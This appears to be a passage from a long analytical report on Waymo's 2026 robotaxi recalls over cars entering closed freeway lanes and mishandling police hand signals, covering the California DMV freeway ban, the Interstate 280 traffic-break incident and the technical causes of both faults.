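The other cause can operate even when the software correctly recognizes that a lane is closed. For example, the car is in slow freeway traffic, with a closed lane to its right. A truck on the left begins to drift toward the car, and another vehicle is close behind. The car can brake and stay in its lane, or it can move between two cones into the empty lane.

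Waymo has not published how its planner compares such options, but a simple scoring rule with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose each path's score is its chance of a collision, in percent, plus a penalty for entering a closed lane, and the car takes the path with the lowest score. If braking has a 3 percent chance of a collision, it scores 3. If the closed lane has a 0.5 percent chance and the penalty is 1, it scores 1.5, and the car drives through the cones. With a penalty of 5, the closed lane scores 5.5, and the car brakes.

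An enormous penalty would not be safe either, because crossing the line of cones might well be the right decision if the truck had a 10 percent chance of hitting the car. With a penalty of 5, the planner would still cross. The estimates matter as much as the penalty. The sensors cannot detect a worker standing behind a parked excavator, so the 0.5 percent may be far too low, and the software may overestimate the danger from the truck. "Inappropriately prioritizing" could describe any of these errors. A planner that learns from examples may also have no single penalty for an engineer to raise.

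Slade's account partly fits this second cause. He said the car tried to merge, could not, and then went through the cones. But avoiding a hazard does not explain why the car would then accelerate, as he described, because the merging traffic was no longer in its way once it had left its lane. If the software had recognized the construction trucks around the car, it should have slowed down. The acceleration suggests that the software treated the closed lane as an ordinary one, so both causes may have contributed to what happened on the ride.

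Research on other driving models suggests that the two causes are hard to separate. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models that choose a path from camera images. The models could detect cones and barriers, but they still based their paths on traffic lights and other familiar features of normal roads. The researchers trained a model to state a maneuver and the reason for it before drawing the path, with the reasons drawn from objects that separate vision software had found in the scene. This cut the average error in the path by a modest 9 percent, and rewarding the model when its path matched the stated maneuver cut the error by a further 3 percent. In such a model, the fault lies in failing to connect the cones to the decision, rather than in seeing the cones or weighing the dangers. In Waymo's design, a faster system does the driving and the vision-language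 model only advises it, but the software still has to make the same connection somewhere.

### From the April restriction to the recall

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on April 20, the day after five of them occurred. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. The committee met the next day and again restricted freeway driving, until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes.

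Waymo publicly confirmed the freeway pause on May 21. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that it covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and that rides on surface streets continued. A day earlier, Waymo had suspended all service in four southern cities because of a separate problem with flooding.

Waymo did not mention a particular incident in its statement to the press. It said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and that its cars safely pass through construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day". At that rate, the fleet would have passed through about 380,000 zones between April 11 and May 18, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 13 incidents. This comparison makes Waymo look better than it should, because the company did not separate freeways from city streets, where most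 of its driving takes place and where a lane closure usually means steering around a trench at 20 mph. Waymo did not publish the more relevant rate, the share of closed freeway lanes and ramps that its cars handled correctly.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher, compared the April measures with Waymo's early responses to school buses and flooded roads. He argued that each time, the company made a quick fix, kept operating, saw more incidents and filed a recall only after prominent news stories. He conceded that the link with news coverage might be a coincidence. He also thought that a company that put safety first would have investigated and perhaps stopped freeway driving after the first incident, on April 11.

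That last criticism is open to question. Waymo's chronology begins with the committee's meeting on April 20, but engineers may already have been looking into the first incident. A single car on a closed ramp could also have been a freak event. Koopman's case is much stronger for the period after April 19. By then Waymo had six examples of cars entering closed freeways, and the measures it adopted seem to have concentrated on closures it could know about in advance. Those measures might have worked well for planned ramp closures in Phoenix without helping when a car swerved between cones to avoid a truck. Koopman similarly concluded that a company is unlikely to track every real-world hazard well enough to restrict its cars accordingly.

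On June 1, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. A week later it decided on a recall.

### What Waymo installed, and when

Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems, in every car that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo left out its other cars because they could not yet do so, not because it had shown that they handled closures better.

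Early coverage fairly described a recall without a remedy. In a June 17 letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the remedy was "currently under development" and that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. The version of NHTSA's recall report with the same date contains only a general promise of software improvements and "additional operational protocols", and a commitment to update the filing once Waymo had deployed a remedy.

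In its amended report of July 2, however, Waymo said the software update began on June 16, the day before the letter. This account is better evidence than the June 17 documents because Waymo wrote it after the rollout and gave specific dates. The June 17 documents probably repeat what Waymo submitted when it reported the defect on June 12, before any car had the new software. The last cars received the update by June 29.

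The amended report also contains the fullest description of the remedy. The new software was supposed to:

- recognize freeway construction zones more reliably
- give those zones more weight against other freeway hazards
- slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone
- respond better to emergency vehicles in that situation

The first two items correspond to the two causes. The third is a fallback for when both fail, and it requires only an indication that the car may be in the wrong place. It might have helped Slade the most, since his car accelerated. The fourth matches his account of a police chase, although Waymo did not connect that item to any particular incident.

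Waymo made two further changes outside the driving software. It improved how it identifies planned construction zones and keeps cars out of them, which addresses the problem at the Phoenix ramps. It also expanded what remote assistance agents can do when a car has already entered a zone, but did not give details.

Neither version of the report describes how Waymo tested the remedy. Neither gives the number of simulated closures, mentions trials with real cones on a closed road, or compares the old and new software at the places where the 13 cars went wrong. Waymo's usual process includes simulation, so it very likely ran some of these tests. The work-zone study by Xie and colleagues suggests why the details matter. Driving models trained only in simulation planned paths that were 7 to 9 meters off on real recordings, compared with less than a meter for models trained on real data. Adding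 simulated scenes to real ones did help, and for one model it cut the share of daytime planned paths that led to a collision from 2.1 to 1.2 percent. The study examined training rather than testing, but simulated closures that are too neat for training would probably make poor tests as well.

### The return to freeways

According to the amended report, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, nine days after the first update and four days before the last. Public freeway rides returned first in Phoenix, on July 29. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow "soon". Waymo did not describe what the cars did in the nearly five weeks between June 25 and July 29, but it probably drove them on freeways without public passengers, as it had before the original launch.

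Riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval. Waymo warned that it might route a car away from the freeway "for reasons known ahead of time", which could include planned road works. But it said in a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Gizmodo, that it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". Waymo attributed the improvement to "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

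Public freeway rides stopped for ten weeks, though Barmann described the episode as a six-week recall that was now ending. A recall also continues after the cars return to service. NHTSA reminded Waymo in its June letter that the company owed eight quarterly reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones.

Waymo also announced that it would soon start driverless testing on freeways in Dallas. Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that Waymo recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes for a second time in November, after California had barred them from the state's freeways. The June remedy therefore didn't handle every closure, though it may have prevented many other incidents.

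## New freeway incidents and California's order, October to November 2026

Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by the fall, a few months after public freeway rides returned. In its November recall report, Waymo counted eight entries between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers. None led to a collision or an injury. The California DMV gave a different list. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, named three cars that drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5, and an incident the next day on Interstate 280, where video showed a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol cars, as Kelety reported.

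### How the two lists fit together

Adding up all these figures gives 15 cars, but that counts some of them twice. The likely total is 11 or 12.

| Date | What happened | In Waymo's count of closed-lane entries? | Named by the DMV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | Yes | Only the three of November 5 |
| November 5 | Three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame | Almost certainly, as three of the eight | Yes |
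| November 6 | One car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 | Unclear | Yes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones | Yes, in addition to the eight | No |

The Burlingame cars fit Waymo's description of the first eight, and the date falls within the same period. The DMV did not mention the remaining five entries, or four if the Interstate 280 car is among the eight. Some may have happened in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

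The Burlingame incident and the one on November 9 were probably separate events four days apart, although both lists contain a group of three cars. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17, dates the Burlingame incident to "last week", which would fit November 9. But it dates the Interstate 280 incident to the same week, and that happened on Friday, November 6, so the article was probably imprecise about the week.

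Accounts also differ on whether the Burlingame cars entered together. Groveman described a single closure, while *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, on the summary site The Machine Record, says the cars entered construction zones "on separate occasions". Both could be true if the cars reached the same closure one after another and misread it in the same way.

The entries on November 9 are the most damaging to Waymo. Three more cars entered closed lanes that day, three days after the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. The entries also show that Waymo still had driverless cars on freeways four days after the Burlingame incident. In May, by contrast, its safety committee had restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes.

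It is less clear which recall, if any, covers the Interstate 280 incident. Waymo's first period ends on November 6, the day of the incident, so the car could be one of the eight. But the software update was also that day, which could explain why the period ends then. Police had closed the freeway with patrol cars rather than cones, and it is unclear whether Waymo classifies that as a closed lane. The other November recall does not clearly cover the incident either, because Waymo said it concerned intersections.

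Waymo had reported 13 entries over 38 days in the spring, and there were 11 over 40 days in the fall, so the pace was similar before and after the June remedy. These counts alone can't show whether the remedy had an effect, because Waymo had more cars by the fall and has not published how many miles they drove on freeways, or how many closures they met, in either period. The definitions also differ. The June defect, as worded in the report that NHTSA published, was driving "at speed" in freeway construction zones, while the November defect was entering closed lanes, which could include slower or briefer entries. The remedy may have lowered the share of closures that Waymo's cars misread, but it did not prevent three cars from entering one closure on the same day.

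### The traffic break on Interstate 280

A traffic break lets police clear a freeway for a few minutes without setting out cones. Suppose a ladder falls onto a freeway where traffic is moving at 60 mph. Two miles before the ladder, an officer turns on the patrol car's lights, weaves across all the lanes and gradually slows to 20 mph, which slows the drivers behind. The last cars ahead of the officer pass the ladder within two minutes, but the patrol car takes about six minutes to reach it. That gives a crew roughly four minutes to drag the ladder off an empty road. If the crew needs longer, officers can stop traffic completely.

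On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280. The Waymo car approached a line of stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard and tried to find a way around it, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Someone in the first row of traffic filmed the car as it edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and paused, and a patrol car swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. It then returned to the line of traffic.

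The highway patrol told NBC Bay Area that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo car. Potter found no report of a citation. By November 17 the video had more than 3.3 million views. Maxwell (2026), in an early account titled *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dated the incident to Tuesday, November 10. The DMV's date of November 6 is more reliable, and Maxwell probably gave the day the video began to spread.

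A traffic break, unlike a coned-off lane, has no cones or signs for driving software to recognize. Agencies cannot list the closure in advance, because officers may decide on it minutes beforehand. The map shows the road ahead as open, and the cameras show it as empty. Only the movements of a few patrol cars signal the closure, and the software has to interpret them as an instruction to everyone behind those cars.

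Software that treats each patrol car as a separate vehicle could easily respond wrongly to a traffic break. On a normal freeway, it is reasonable to change lanes to pass a slow car, and drivers are supposed to move away from a police car stopped at the roadside to give officers room. In a traffic break, either maneuver could send a car through the gap between two patrol cars. Waymo has not explained which of these errors, if any, its car made, but the video is consistent with both.

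The car's hesitation suggests at least some uncertainty in its software, which normally prompts a request for remote assistance. It is not public whether the car made one. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident, before or afterward, so a remote agent answering a request would have had to use the car's cameras to work out what the officers were doing.

A mistake could have had serious consequences, because a traffic break protects people or equipment on the road ahead and the crew relies on no car getting past. The officers stopped the Waymo car themselves, at low speed. If it had gotten through, the freeway would have been open between it and whoever was picking up the debris.

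### What the DMV ordered, and why

The order took effect on November 11, five days after the traffic break, and became public on November 17. The DMV applied it to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Restricting only the deployment permit might have let Waymo keep testing empty driverless cars on freeways. The order covers every freeway in the state, although both incidents the DMV named took place near San Francisco.

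Some descriptions of the order were too broad. KQED reported that the state had stopped Waymo from operating or testing its "autonomous vehicles" on freeways, but Groveman's term was "driverless vehicles". Potter reported that Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which KQED's wording would rule out.

The DMV based its finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" on "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" with workers and equipment. It noted that the incursions had continued despite restrictions and fixes that followed similar incidents on May 18. The department did not mention the April incursions, presumably because they happened in Arizona.

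The traffic break played a smaller part in the order than its publicity suggests. The finding concerns construction zones, and a single car that police quickly stopped would be weak evidence of a recurring hazard. Groveman told KQED that the incident contributed, but *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) presented the video as the reason for the order. The "again" in the headline is also misleading, because Waymo itself had announced the freeway pause in May.

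The California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists location among the limits the department can impose under its April rules when public safety requires it. The DMV could therefore bar Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its permits in force. Suspending the deployment permit would have ended hundreds of thousands of weekly rides on ordinary streets because of a fault on freeways.

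The DMV may not have needed such a broad order. No one had been hurt, and the known entries were rare compared with the number of trips. Road crews do much of their work at night, so the department could have barred Waymo from freeways only at night, or only where it knew of planned roadwork. Either limit would have preserved most freeway rides.

But that approach depends on knowing when and where closures will be, and both incidents the DMV named are evidence against it. Waymo had already improved how its cars avoid planned closures as part of the June remedy, and three cars still drove into one near Burlingame. A traffic break can happen at any hour. The DMV also had to consider that every car in the fleet might misread the next closure in the same way, and that the people at risk would include workers on foot. After two rounds of incidents within seven months, and a fix that did not prevent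 the second, a complete ban until Waymo could explain the failures seems reasonable.

### What else the 2026 rules changed

The April rules also changed how a company qualifies for a permit and how it must handle emergencies. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the DMV planned to phase in others over the following months.

A company must now test with a safety driver in the car, then test without a driver, and only then apply to carry the public. For ordinary cars, each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The required mileage would probably not reveal a fault like the one on freeways. Thousands of Waymo cars together entered closed lanes only 11 times in 40 days, so a company could easily complete 50,000 miles without such an entry.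 A safety case could be more useful, because the company must explain in it how its cars recognize a closure and what happens if they fail to.

The rules require each car to have a two-way communication link for emergencies, and the company must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials send an electronic message to keep cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct any cars already there to leave. This would work well for a large fire or a long police standoff, but less well for a traffic break, which may be over within minutes. Officers would need to send the message before they began to slow the traffic. On Interstate 280, they could act faster by putting a patrol car in the way.

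Companies also have to report more data, including system failures, hard braking, immobilized cars and more detail on collisions. These categories may miss a car that drives between two cones and continues down an empty lane, because it may not brake hard, stop or hit anything, and its software may not register a failure. Unless another reporting rule covers such entries, the DMV may have to learn about them from highway patrol officers, road crews, a video or the company. That could explain why the DMV's public list was shorter than Waymo's.

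### What Waymo has to demonstrate

The order has no end date. Groveman said it will remain in effect until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions" to address the deficiencies behind the order. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, MyNewsLA reported. This domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, in which a company has declared that its cars can drive.

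These conditions are broader than the incidents. Better cone detection alone would not meet them, because the car must also respond safely to what it detects and the DMV also asked about emergency vehicles. The reference to other situations lets the department ask about hazards that have not yet caused an incident. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) described the requirement as "sufficient evidence", but the DMV has not publicly said how much that is.

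The amount of evidence needed could be large because the failures are rare. Suppose the DMV wanted to be 95 percent confident that Waymo's cars misread fewer than one freeway closure in 1,000. The cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without an error, provided those closures were a fair sample of the ones they normally meet. Success at 3,000 nearly identical closures would be much weaker evidence, since the June software may well have handled common layouts and failed on unusual ones.

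Waymo also has to gather this evidence without driverless cars on California's freeways. Its specialists can supervise the software as it drives past real closures, but a careful specialist will take over before the car crosses a line of cones, so Waymo has to use simulation to estimate what the car would have done. It can also rerun recordings of the 11 fall entries with new software. That test is necessary, but closures the engineers have never seen would be a better test, especially if someone outside Waymo chose them.

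The DMV will review Waymo's corrective measures and decide whether freeway driving can resume. It can keep the restriction if deficiencies remain or if new information shows that the hazard continues. It has not announced how long the review will take.

### Waymo's response and the wider pause

Waymo said the "construction zone encounters" on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. It said its surface-street service was still operating safely, with more than half a million trips a week. The company did not mention the traffic break in the statement that several outlets published.

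None of the 11 entries ended in a collision, but that is too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 10 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 31 percent chance of no collisions in 11 entries. The outcome also depends on where workers are standing, which the software does not control.

Potter also quoted Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called the incursions "recurring". Isolated incidents would normally have unrelated causes, but these cars all did much the same thing, several of them on the same day. Waymo also recalled the whole fleet eight days after the order, which is hard to reconcile with the incidents having little in common. Waymo's description is fair if it means that nearly all freeway trips passed without trouble.

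Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its three freeway markets outside California. This was sensible because the cars run shared software, and a closure in Phoenix presents much the same problem as one in Burlingame.

The pause most likely began between November 11 and 17. Rivers wrote that Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide shortly after California's ban, and Potter wrote that it did so days after the DMV's finding. On November 17, Waymo referred to the restriction as already in place but did not say when it began. The pause and the order became public on November 17 or 18, which is why some headlines seem to date the pause to then. The pause cannot have covered the whole network before November 9, because three cars entered closed freeway lanes that day.

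Reports also varied on what had stopped. The headline on Aguilar Prieto's CNN article referred to "all US freeway operations", while EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) described a pause in commercial rides. The second description is more accurate, since testing with specialists at the wheel continued.

The main effect on passengers was longer trips. Waymo's service around Los Angeles had grown to include Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine. A ride from central Los Angeles to Irvine is about 40 miles.

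*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal, made before these incidents, for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Such standards could be relevant to the traffic break if they also required cars to recognize and obey police on a freeway, but they would do less about an unstaffed line of cones.

On November 30, nearly three weeks after the order, Rivers reported that Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix for closed lanes. Even with that fix, Waymo could not return to California's freeways until it also satisfied the DMV, including on emergency vehicles. It could return sooner in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where it had chosen to pause.

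## The two recalls of November 2026

Waymo filed both recalls with NHTSA on Thursday, November 19, and announced them the next day. It had finished updating its cars for manual traffic control on November 6, but it had no remedy for closed freeway lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, made this difference clear, but some accounts treated the two recalls as one. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, wrote that a software update would handle the recall, which was true only of the manual traffic control fault.

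### Dates, numbers and a stray count

The closed-lane recall is number 26E086. Waymo filed both recalls on the same day. If it met the deadline of five working days after deciding that it had a safety defect, it decided this for both defects on November 12 or later. By then the DMV's order was in force, and the cars had been running the update for manual traffic control for at least six days.

NHTSA had published the closed-lane recall report by November 28, when Wilkins quoted from it. Earlier stories relied largely on Waymo's statement, and one gave the wrong vehicle count. The Machine Record notes that this story gave 3,871 vehicles for the two recalls, which is the number in NHTSA's June recall report. Its headline also mentions "Phoenix Robotaxi Incidents", and the June recall was partly about cars entering closed ramps in Phoenix. The writer probably took the number from the older filing.

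The correct figure is 4,488 cars for each recall. Hale and Rivers both give it, and Wilkins wrote that Waymo had recalled over 4,400 cars. The figure also fits the wider scope of the November recalls. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) reported that the June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation ADS. Each November recall covers the whole driverless fleet, which includes both generations and had grown since June, so the two counts match.

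In June, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled systems had the defect. The November estimates are presumably the same, since the cars run the same software.

### The closed-lane defect in June and in November

The two freeway recalls look alike, but Waymo changed the wording.

| | June 2026 (26E035) | November 2026 (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| ADS generation | Fifth | Fifth and sixth |
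| What a car may do | Enter a freeway construction zone and drive there at speed | Enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it |
| Stated cause | Wrongly prioritizing other hazards, failing to recognize the zone, or both | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes |
| Entries listed | 13, from April 11 to May 18 | 11, from October 1 to November 9 |
| Remedy at the time of filing | In development | In development |

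The November cause comes from Wilkins, who credited the phrase to the DMV but linked it to the recall report. The description of what a car may do comes from Waymo's statement, reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the fault arises in "unusual circumstances".

"Closed lane" is broader than "construction zone", so the new wording covers situations that the June wording left out, such as when police close a lane after a crash or a city closes a ramp for a marathon. The new wording also drops the phrase "at speed", though this may mean little, because NHTSA had already summarized the earlier defect in its June letter to Waymo as entering a closed construction zone and continuing to drive.

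The change in the stated cause is more informative. Other hazards led to the planning error in June, but the phrase in the November report does not mention them. Waymo may have concluded that the June update fixed the planning error but left a problem with recognizing closures. However, "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognizes a closure and drives in anyway.

"Improperly recognizing" also differs slightly from June's "failing to recognize", because software can detect a closure and still get it wrong. For example, if a crew closes the two right-hand lanes of a freeway, the software might register only the outermost one as closed and treat the next lane as open.

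### Why the fault came back

The evidence best supports an incomplete June remedy as the reason the fault returned after Waymo had already issued a recall for it. Three other causes are plausible and could have contributed. The cars may have met different kinds of closures, a later software release may have undone part of the repair, or the problem may have come with the sixth generation.

A simpler explanation, that some cars never received the repair, is unlikely. The June update had reached every driverless car by the end of that month. In the amended report NHTSA published, Waymo also said new cars would receive the latest release, so cars added later should have had the repair too.

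The newer ADS can explain at most part of the problem. Sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not cover, were driving on freeways by the fall and could have added to the number of entries. But Wilkins reported that the incidents involved both generations. Waymo also recalled its fifth-generation cars again, which it would have had no reason to do if only the newer system had the defect.

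The known incidents also don't look very different from those in the spring. On November 9, three cars entered lanes that a crew had coned off for construction, much as seven cars had done in May. The three cars near Burlingame on November 5 also entered a construction zone. These cars account for six of the 11 entries, so a new kind of closure could explain at most the other five.

A later software release is harder to rule out. Waymo's school bus fault began with a new software release in 2025, and a model that learns from examples can lose some of an earlier improvement when engineers retrain it for another purpose. The timing also loosely fits. Waymo's list of entries begins on October 1, nine weeks after public freeway rides returned. There were eight entries in the following 37 days, and at that rate there would have been about 14 in the previous nine weeks. If there were none, something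 probably changed around the start of October.

But less driving and some luck, rather than a change in the software, could explain the quiet August and September. Public rides returned first in Phoenix, to riders who had joined an interest list, so the cars probably drove far fewer freeway miles in August than in October. The entries also came in groups, and one misread closure can produce three entries in a night.

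Waymo could settle the matter by running the software it installed in June on the sensor recordings from the fall entries. If the June version recognized the closures and the October version did not, a later release undid the repair, and Waymo would mainly need better checks for old faults before each release. If both versions failed, the June repair never covered those closures, and Waymo would need to train the software on the kinds of closures the cars misread.

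For now, the main evidence that the June remedy was incomplete is the similarity between the two recalls. In June, Waymo promised better recognition of freeway construction zones. Five months later, it again named recognition as the fault, in cars that had received the June software and at sites with the same kinds of cones. The remedy may have helped, but it did not eliminate the defect as replacing a faulty brake hose would.

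### The interim restriction

Waymo's immediate measure is to keep its cars off freeways, so they cannot enter closed freeway lanes. Rivers compared it with the flood recall in May, when Waymo also filed without a permanent fix and limited where its cars could drive.

Waymo had first tried a narrower measure, the software change of November 6. Its stated aim of reducing "exposure" suggests that Waymo wanted its cars to encounter fewer closures, perhaps through routing, rather than to interpret them better. Such a measure works only for closures Waymo knows about in time, a limitation that the complete ban on freeway driving does not have.

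Neither the ban nor the recall covers closed lanes on ordinary streets, although interpreting them requires many of the same software capabilities.

Waymo still had no permanent remedy on November 30, 11 days after the filing. In June, it began installing its remedy four days after filing, but that remedy did not solve the problem. The slower pace could mean that the problem is harder than Waymo first thought, or that the company is testing the new software more thoroughly.

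When the remedy is ready, Waymo will have to amend the recall report, as it did in June. If the amendment is as detailed as the last one, it will show whether Waymo is improving recognition again or adding some other protection, such as a rule that slows the car whenever cones appear beside its lane.

### The collision behind the manual traffic control recall

The other recall began with a collision. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The article does not give the place or date, what the car hit, or whether anyone was hurt. Waymo's statement that there were no collisions or injuries applied only to the closed freeway lanes.

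The phrase "followed directions" could refer to two events. The car might have stopped when the officer told it to, then driven off once it lost sight of the officer. Or it might have moved forward when the officer waved it on, then missed a later signal to stop. Rivers described the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which supports the first reading.

The fault resembles the school bus fault in NHTSA's December 2025 recall report. In both cases, a car could recognize the reason to stop and then set off too soon, but the causes differ because the new fault involved an officer the car could no longer detect.

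### How software reads a traffic officer

Suppose a football game has just ended. The traffic lights outside the stadium are working, but an officer standing in the middle of an intersection is directing cars by hand. A Waymo car approaches with a green light.

The car has to find the officer among hundreds of people on foot. Detecting a person is routine for driving software, but interpreting the person's arm movements is harder. A common method reduces the body to a stick figure, with points at the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and tracks those points from one frame to the next. In a camera image that is 5,000 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view, an arm 50 meters away is about 60 pixels long, but a hand is only about nine pixels wide. The software can therefore tell a raised arm from a lowered one from much farther away than it can tell an open palm from a pointing finger.

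The robotaxi then has to judge whether this person has the authority to direct traffic. A uniform, a reflective vest, a lighted wand, a patrol car parked nearby and the behavior of other drivers all help, but none is conclusive. Someone in a vest may be a road worker with authority over a lane or a fan waving to a friend. Hogan asked what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light.

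How certain the car should be that a person has authority depends on what the person is signaling it to do. If the car ignores a real officer's signal to stop, it may hit someone, while stopping for an impostor mostly loses time. If the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second, the car should stop whenever there is more than about a 1 percent chance that the person has authority. The risks are reversed for a signal to drive through a red light, because obeying an impostor could cause a crash and ignoring an officer mostly causes delay. With the same ratio, the car should obey that signal only if there is at least about a 99 percent chance that the person has authority.

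The numbers are invented, but they show why a single threshold for both signals would work badly. A low threshold would let a prankster send cars through red lights, while a high one would let cars drive past a real officer whose uniform the cameras could not make out. The low threshold for stopping also has a drawback, because anyone could trap a robotaxi by raising a hand.

The software must also interpret the officer's signals. An officer often gives two at once, with a raised palm for one street and a sweeping arm for another, so the software has to work out which applies to the car. The officer's position and the direction of their face and body are better guides than the gesture alone. The software also needs more than one camera frame, because an arm halfway up could be the start of a command to stop or the middle of a wave.

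Response time also matters, because Waymo relies on its slower vision-language model to interpret hand signals. If the model takes one second to respond, a car traveling at 25 mph covers 11 meters before the result arrives. The faster software therefore needs to slow the car as soon as it detects someone who might be directing traffic, before the slower model has interpreted the gesture.

In the example, the officer raises a palm and the car stops, even though its light is green. Then a bus turns through the intersection and hides the officer for five seconds. The cameras still show a green light but no longer show the officer. If the car's software decides only from what it can detect at that moment, the car may set off as soon as the bus leaves enough room. A human driver would wait, because they would remember the officer and know that the bus is blocking their view.

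Software can do the same if it distinguishes a blocked view from an empty road. Suppose it assigns a 95 percent probability that the officer is still holding traffic, and its detector misses an officer in plain view 5 percent of the time. If the view is clear and the detector finds nobody, the probability should fall to about 49 percent. If a second, independent check also finds nobody, it should fall to about 5 percent. But if a bus is blocking the view, the detector would find nobody whether the officer was there or not, so the probability should stay at 95 percent. A program that fails to account for the bus would stop obeying the officer after two checks, which might take a fraction of a second.

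The collision that led to the recall best fits this kind of error. If the car was following the officer's directions, its software had already detected the officer, treated the directions as binding and interpreted the signal correctly. It then failed to keep following them. Improving the cameras or training the software on more hand signals would do little to prevent that failure.

Making the car wait indefinitely would also be unsafe, because officers sometimes leave while a truck is hiding them, and the car would then block the street. The software needs a condition for moving again, such as a new signal from the officer or a clear view of an intersection with nobody directing traffic. The car could also request help from a remote assistance agent, but the agent relies on the car's cameras, so the bus would block the agent's view too. In a blackout, too many cars might request help at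 once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

Claims Journal gives the date Waymo completed its update but does not explain how the new software retains an officer's command, how long a car now waits after losing sight of the officer, or what causes it to proceed.

Hogan also raised a problem that connects the two recalls. An officer might divert traffic from a street onto a freeway, where Waymo's cars are not currently allowed. Obeying would violate the interim restriction and, in California, the DMV's order, while refusing would mean ignoring a police officer, quite possibly with a line of traffic behind the car. The safest response would probably be to stop before the ramp, out of the way if possible, and get human help, but the software would have to work out where the detour leads before the car commits to it.

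### Whether the recalls cover the traffic break

The manual traffic control recall probably does not cover the November 6 incident on Interstate 280, when a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo described that recall as concerning "intersections with manual traffic control", but the freeway had no intersection, and the officers directed traffic by moving their cars. The errors also differ, since the car in the recall stopped and then lost sight of an officer, while the car on the freeway was trying to get around patrol cars directly in front of it.

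Waymo also finished the update on the day of the traffic break. If the freeway incident had prompted the update, Waymo's engineers would have had to write, test and install it within hours.

The closed-lane recall is a closer match, and Rivers described the traffic break as part of that recall's background. But the entries Waymo described for November 9 involved cones, and no cones marked the closure on Interstate 280. The June remedy's improved response to emergency vehicles would probably not have helped either, because it applies only when the ADS detects that it may be in a construction zone.

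Waymo could therefore fix both recalled defects and still have cars that misread a traffic break. The DMV's conditions for a return to freeways are broader than the recalls because they include emergency vehicles. Hogan argued that the traffic break and the hand signals are part of one larger problem, because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. His argument is persuasive as a description of the problem but misleading as a guide to the recalls, since a repair that helps a car keep track of an officer's raised palm will not help it interpret a weaving patrol car.

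### The dispute over recalling after a fix

Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It said they were part of validating and refining the technology as it expands to "more complex driving environments". SelfDrivingCars360, writing about the June recall, reported that Waymo says it files recalls proactively, sometimes after it has already installed the fix.

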